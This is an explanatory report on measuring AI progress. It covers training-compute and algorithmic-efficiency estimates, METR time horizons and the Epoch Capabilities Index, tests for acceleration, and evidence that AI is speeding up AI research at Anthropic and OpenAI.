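Developers know their own training compute, which outsiders can only estimate. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been fast enough to be the main source of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Anthropic's figure for most Claude models of 2026 is under 10²⁶ operations, which includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Our World in Data reports that the highest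 outside estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks his company trains more efficiently than its rivals, although he cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Kaplan's charts, with figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also show progress that studies of pre-training miss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a pre-training loss of about 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. OpenAI's o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149 to GPT-4o's 127. It also beats GPT-4.5, which scores 137 despite a clearly lower loss. Kaplan attributes such jumps to reinforcement learning. Part of the gain comes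 from more compute as well as better methods, because reinforcement learning itself takes compute and reasoning models use more of it for every answer.

Pre-training has improved too, and recently much faster. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Using those losses, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Steady growth in compute would not produce such a sudden change. This suggests that either the compute used in OpenAI's training runs suddenly grew much faster or its methods and data improved abruptly, but the loss curve alone can't show which.

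Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated is plausible, but a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations does not prove it. Outsiders would need to know how fast training compute grew across successive Claude models to separate its contribution from that of algorithms. A model can also learn from a larger one. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates developers' compute, suspects in a reply to backslashN that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model. Opus 4.8's compute total would not include the larger model's training run.

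Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. This is consistent with his claim about algorithms, because a company can keep its final training runs the same size while running more and more experiments to find better methods.

Developers' efficiency figures can also count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes this figure because seven years at that rate would mean a 16,000-fold gain, and suggests that some of the claimed growth is probably growth in compute. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but outsiders who assume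 constant utilisation have already counted the recovered operations as extra compute. Kaplan avoids this error by counting the operations a run performs.

### How overestimated compute biases the efficiency estimates

If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they credit compute with progress that came from better methods. In the formula at the start, overestimating F by a factor of x lowers the calculated b by k × ln x, so the model looks x times less efficient than it is. This changes the estimated yearly rate of efficiency gains only if the error changes over time. A fourfold overestimate for every model, for example, would leave the rate the same.

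Nesov's estimates give an idea of how large the error could be. He had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and after Anthropic's disclosure he worked through what a figure four times lower would imply. If outsiders were right about the compute used for the frontier models of two years ago but overestimate it fourfold for today's, their estimate of compute's yearly growth factor is twice the true one, because the square root of four is two. The yearly growth factor for efficiency is then twice what they believe.

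Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and that k is 0.168. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26, each year. They estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which leaves about 4.5-fold growth in training compute, so algorithms account for 54% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. With the correction, efficiency grows about twelvefold a year and compute 2.2-fold, and algorithms' share rises to 75%. The 26-fold total does not change, because it comes from the capability scores. The correction to their estimate could be much smaller, since their data end in November 2025, before the models that Kaplan described, and cover many developers besides Anthropic.

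The same mistake can push catch-up estimates the other way. Suppose a Claude model is the first to reach some score, using 10²⁶ operations, but outsiders believe it used 4 × 10²⁶. A year later, an open model reaches that score with a published 10²⁵ operations. The gain looks fortyfold but is tenfold. MIRI's analysis mostly excludes models whose compute is a guess, but leaving them out can also exaggerate the gain. If a model with secret compute reached the score earlier and with less compute than the first model in the data, the line starts too high and falls too steeply. Better compute figures could therefore raise the sixfold estimate and lower the sixtyfold one.

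## Are AI capabilities growing exponentially?

Any claim that AI capabilities are growing exponentially depends on how capabilities are measured, as do estimates of algorithmic efficiency. The same progress can look exponential on one measure and linear on another, as it does on the two best-known ones. METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, has multiplied by a roughly constant factor each year, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores, has risen by a roughly constant number of points. Both the yearly factor and the yearly point gain have been larger since 2024.

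### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 of them, nearly all related to software, and none would take a skilled person more than about 30 hours. Software engineers attempt each task under the same conditions as the models, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

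Each model then attempts each task several times, usually eight, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by the researcher Alexander Barry, gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability:

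80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. It completes 98% of one-minute tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand the model a day's work. The 12 hours is how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works, which METR ignores.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve fitting doesn't use release dates, so the exponential pattern comes from the data.

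### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and the seven-month doubling time, or 3.3-fold growth a year. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

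METR revised its tasks in January 2026, between those two reports, and published doubling times for both the old tasks and the new ones.

| Published | Tasks | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original suite | 2019–2025 | 7 months (213 days) | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | Original 170 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| January 2026 | Revised 228 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
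| January 2026 | Original 170 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| January 2026 | Revised 228 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Latest trend | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10× |

Much of the apparent doubling in pace between the first report and the last comes from the period covered, because the seven-month doubling time is an average that goes back to 2019. On the original 170 tasks, models released since 2024 already showed a doubling time of 109 days. This is the cleanest evidence that growth sped up, since the tasks stayed the same.

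The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Two tasks that each take people ten hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a ten-hour horizon on one set of tasks may not reflect the same ability as a ten-hour horizon on another.

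Combining results from different task sets can reverse the conclusion. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the revised tasks in early 2026. Comparing this directly with the 27 hours from November would suggest that the horizon had doubled only once in about eight months, a sharp slowdown. But the November tasks are harder, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

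### How the ECI joins benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near 100%, so it can't separate models within either group. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They assumed that each model has one capability number, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise from low to high. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

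score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

The benchmarks overlap, so this method can compare models that were never run on the same one. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B's capability is 2.2 units above A's and C's is 1.4 units above B's, which puts C 3.6 units above A.

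Epoch AI then scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Adding harder benchmarks lets the index keep measuring progress after old ones saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that one number oversimplifies what a model can do, and that developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks without improving it elsewhere. In tests on simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Such a doubling might be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates that question with company data.

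### A straight line and an exponential at once

The table lists Epoch AI's ECI scores alongside time horizons on METR's 228 tasks. The last column is based on the assumption that the horizon doubles with every 4.1 points of ECI, a rate chosen to match GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon | Horizon if it doubles every 4.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 min | 3.5 min |
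| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 60 min | 52 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 121 min | 123 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.1 | 101 min | 66 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 320 min | 212 min |

The simple rule comes close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, but the two Opus models do better on METR's software tasks than their ECI scores would predict. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points in 29 months, or about 10 points a year, while the time horizon grew 61-fold, doubling every 4.9 months. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

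Percentage growth in the ECI is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Going from 130 to 150 is a 15% rise, but Epoch AI could just as well have set the two reference models at 30 and 50, which would make it 67%. Horizons are measured in hours, which have a real zero, so a horizon can meaningfully double, though that doesn't mean the model is twice as capable.

To show whether AI progress is exponential, a scale would need units that each represent the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability has such units. A small increase in a benchmark score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

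Using METR's own data, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They also estimated each model's ability without using human completion times. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, so the exponential growth in horizons corresponds to nearly linear growth in estimated ability.

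Both descriptions are valid. The horizon in hours has grown exponentially, and it is the measure needed to predict when a model could complete a month-long software project. But concluding that AI is becoming "exponentially more intelligent" requires an assumption that neither measure supports.

### Testing for acceleration

Showing that the trend changed is easier than establishing its shape. Switching to another smooth scale can bend a straight line but can't put a sudden kink in it, so a break at about the same time on several scales is evidence that something really changed. Epoch AI looked for such a break and found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% around April 2024, about six months before the smaller speed-up in the time horizon.

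Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, the second was a line that could bend once, and the third was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The other five, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, steepened continuously. Because the time horizon was in logarithms, a straight line on that measure means exponential growth, and a steepening curve means faster-than-exponential growth.

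Curves with more adjustable parts usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added one more model and repeated. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several developments coincided, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, so this test can't show which caused the speed-up.

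WeirdML showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on restricted conditions like WeirdML's. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

### Exponential, faster than exponential or an S-curve?

In the best fit, therefore, the time horizon follows one exponential before reasoning models and a steeper one after them. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking would lead to a very different forecast. But Epoch AI found that several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the data cannot exclude continuous acceleration. METR's figures are weak evidence against it. The November doubling time of 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for models since 2024.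 If the doubling time were shrinking steadily, the later figure should be lower, although the change of tasks could hide this.

The S-curve is harder to test. Any benchmark scored from 0 to 100% produces one, even if ability rises without limit, because no model can score more than 100%. Flattening scores on an old test are therefore no evidence that AI is reaching a ceiling. Epoch AI's eight candidate curves did not include an S-curve. The line with one bend could have shown a slowdown, but on the three measures that accelerated, the curves that did well all became steeper.

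There is good reason to expect some slowing. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, put the recent pace at about ten times a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. A developer that raises reinforcement learning's share of compute from 1% to 50% can increase the amount 50-fold without buying more chips. After that, it can't double the amount unless total compute grows. The November report still found growth of ten times a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. That supports a continuing exponential through late 2026, but the early part of an S-curve would look the same.

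### How wide are the error bars?

For any single model, they are very wide. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. The strongest models pass most of the suite, so a few long tasks with guessed lengths determine their horizons. Barry's METR note gives several examples of how sensitive the results are:

- For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.
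- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of tasks on which the model did very well.
- About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

Noise in the human times probably inflates the horizons of the best models, because the longest tasks tend to include those whose lengths METR has overestimated. When Barry limited every task to eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%. He replies to the critics that most reasonable changes to the method leave the results inside METR's published intervals. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

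METR's estimate of the growth rate is much more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that differs between weak and strong models can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

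One untested source of bias is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, who finish sooner than a typical engineer would. If so, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR estimates, and the true doubling time is shorter.

For the old seven-month trend to still hold, METR would have to be overestimating the time horizons of the latest models by a factor of 6.5 relative to those of early 2025 models. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sevenfold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 47-fold. The known statistical problems are too small to explain that gap, though they are large enough to make the difference between a seven-hour and a 12-hour horizon meaningless.

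### Tidy tasks and real work

Better statistics can't fix a set of tasks that differs from real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result, which few office jobs have. To measure how much this matters in software, METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI agents' code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. They would have rejected about half of it, according to METR's *Notes*, which warns against a naive reading of benchmark scores. The agents might have done better with human feedback, which a real colleague would get.

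The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is far larger. He compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. His ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

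Part of this gap comes from the conversion. Naam's reconstruction gives the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. His comparison is therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating from the ECI than against METR's measurements.

Some real requests are also impossible for any model, because a file is missing or the instructions make no sense. If 15% of requests were impossible, the model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests of a given length. Its 80% horizon would fall from 1.2 hours to seven minutes, with no change in its ability.

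Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. A constant share of impossible requests would not explain this, because it would lower the horizon by a constant factor without changing its growth rate. Staff may have given the newer models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, and four months is a short period. But if the slow growth continues, it would mean that progress on METR's tasks is a poor guide to progress in real research.

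METR has responded mainly by changing the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the longer and more open-ended tasks in the November update. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

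This difference fits developers' reliance on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration also mostly cover programming and mathematics. Outside software, the concept of a time horizon can fail because the time people need for a task may only weakly predict whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the concept to questions about videos, and another study of a broad range of economically useful tasks, as finding this weak relationship.

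METR doesn't treat a long horizon as proof that a model can do a whole job. In its test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on work that is hard to score, but nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for that work because it has no dependable score.

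## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Capabilities have improved faster since 2024 on most of the measures Epoch AI tested, but this doesn't show whether AI is part of the cause. The evidence on that comes from software teams and AI companies, and it uses units that are easy to confuse. Companies count the code their models write and ask staff about labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Neither number measures how much faster overall progress is. A researcher who writes eight times as much code may do only twice as much research. If every researcher worked twice as fast, overall progress would still be less than twice as fast, because experiments would take as long to run as before and part of the progress comes from larger training runs.

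### Trials with programmers

The most rigorous early evidence suggested that AI slowed developers down. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

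The trial covered only changes to large code bases by people who already knew them very well, and the models of early 2025 had time horizons of about an hour. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and described the new data in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Among developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took about 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits saved about 4%. Both figures probably understate the gain, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI may well have helped most on those. As the tools improved, METR found it harder to recruit people willing to work without them, so no comparable trial exists for the models of late 2026.

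The first trial's finding about perception has held up better than its finding about speed. Participants thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had actually slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust later surveys in which staff estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

More than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 came from Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Reported shares elsewhere in software are much lower. Fortune (2026) cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and a study in *Science* estimating that AI wrote 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

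Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies a large one. If each line is worth as much as before 2025, he finds that all the standard economic models put the uplift from coding agents above twofold. A simple model shows how that can happen:

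research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s, where s is coding's share of the job. That factor is 2 if coding is a third of the job and 2.8 if it is half. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with his modelling. The assumption about the value of a line of code is also doubtful, because some of the new code does work that people had chosen to leave undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years.

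In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, the claim would mean the AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised another Anthropic staff survey, from the company's February risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

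Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But the task is scored automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind.

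To test judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The rise between models is informative, but the 64% alone is not evidence that Claude has better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong.

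OpenAI's data resemble Anthropic's. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research division's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked, according to a Chinese news report by 龙, *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. Until June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes this as three days of work by agents for each day of work by people. But the figure measures running time, and an agent can finish a week's work in an hour or run all night without getting a useful result.

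The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its compute grew a lot over the same period, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Decisions about what to work on, or whether to continue, were still a small part of what the agents produced. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these counts have.

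### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Code and experiments are useful only if the models get better sooner, and METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the first outside attempt to measure that with a company's own data. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and reviewed records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. It relied on Anthropic's records of the unreleased models' scores and did not ask to try the models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

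The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating each by the day most employees could use it. This matters because a model can help with research for months before its public release, or even if it is never released.

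| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

On the main estimate, Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as in the previous two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only statistical noise in one analysis. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty, because it shows how much the estimate depends on METR's choices. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first reason is right, the doubling partly reflects a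 baseline that was too low.

METR also guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace had doubled and the causes simply add up, AI would have added 80% of the old pace and everything else 20%. METR says it is substantially uncertain about this and thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. People are still essential, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

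### What the redactions do to the case

Anthropic could redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss.

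This weakens the conclusion about what caused the acceleration more than the one about the slope. Readers can examine the AECI scores and argue about the slope, but they can't check the 80%, because almost all of METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are in the redacted material. METR reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that the researchers on both sides, even after seeing it, remain very uncertain.

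The unpublished evidence appears to be at least as strong as the public evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had boosted its research substantially but had not doubled it. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

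METR's independence also has limits. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. The check would not have changed the acceleration estimate, but dropping it shows that Anthropic controlled what METR could examine.

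### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates a roughly tenfold labour uplift in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.

Her first assumption is that capability depends on effective compute, and that training compute has kept growing at its old rate. Better algorithms must then supply the whole acceleration. If algorithms accounted for a share *a* of progress before, and efficiency now grows *m* times as fast, then

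overall pace = a × m + (1 − a)

The pace doubles when *m* equals 1 + 1/*a*. The earlier estimates of *a*, 54% and 75%, give an *m* of 2.9 and 2.3, respectively. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up may be smaller than twofold and AI may not be its only cause.

Her second assumption is that labour and experiment compute matter equally in the search for better algorithms:

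pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by a factor of *m* squared, because the two inputs have equal weight. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9. If labour had a weight of one third, the uplift would be *m* cubed, or 8 to 27. With a weight of two thirds, it would be about 3 to 5.

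Her third assumption is that ideas get harder to find. After six months at double speed, researchers have used up a year's worth of ideas, and keeping up that speed takes the labour and compute the company would have had six months later. The company doesn't have that compute yet, so extra labour has to make up for both. At the growth rates estimated for OpenAI, R&D compute grows 3.3-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, so their product grows 5.3-fold a year, or 2.3-fold in six months. An uplift of 4 would therefore have to rise to about 9 to maintain double speed. If efficiency had instead been growing at three times its old rate for those six months, the same calculation would give an uplift of nearly 50. Cotra was therefore right to qualify her tenfold figure with "maybe".

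The starting speed-up affects the result at least as much. The next table assumes that algorithms previously supplied two thirds of progress, weights labour and compute equally, and leaves out the third step.

| Overall pace | Growth in algorithmic efficiency needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.15× | 1.3× |
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 2×, with AI causing 80% of the rise | 2.2× | 4.8× |
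| 2×, with AI causing all of it | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 2.8× | 3.7× | 14× |

Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as every researcher living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people. Her estimate is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about twelvefold. The match offers limited reassurance, because the developers METR studied in 2025 were so wrong about their own speed. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be evidence for that. Someone who finds a tenfold uplift implausible could instead conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

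Before the assessment, many specialists would have estimated only a small speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Several forecasters have since moved their dates for automated AI research earlier.

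### Other explanations for the acceleration

More training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, but METR is confident that it was not the cause. Kaplan's later disclosure about the compute used to train Claude models fits that finding. But if compute for experiments grew faster than before, Cotra's calculation requires less extra labour. Anthropic rented a lot of computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, but outsiders don't know how much of it went to research rather than to serving customers.

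A single unusually large model could also lift the curve once without changing its slope. Mythos Preview, the first model in a larger family than Opus, arrived in the spring, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) describes it as half a year's normal progress in two months. Mowshowitz grants that one could argue from the public models alone for a jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump and a smaller acceleration could have happened together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Under the assumptions of the table above, that slope needs an uplift of about 3.8 instead of 6.3.

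Benchmark tuning might account for some of the rise. AECI includes Anthropic's internal tests, many of which are close to saturation, and outside estimates in the spring put Mythos roughly on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index, as Todd reported. Tuning to internal tests can't be the whole explanation, because the public index also shows Anthropic's models improving faster from late 2025. A harder problem is that both indices mostly measure well-specified tasks. AI may have become much better at improving models on tasks that a program can grade, while helping less with other work.

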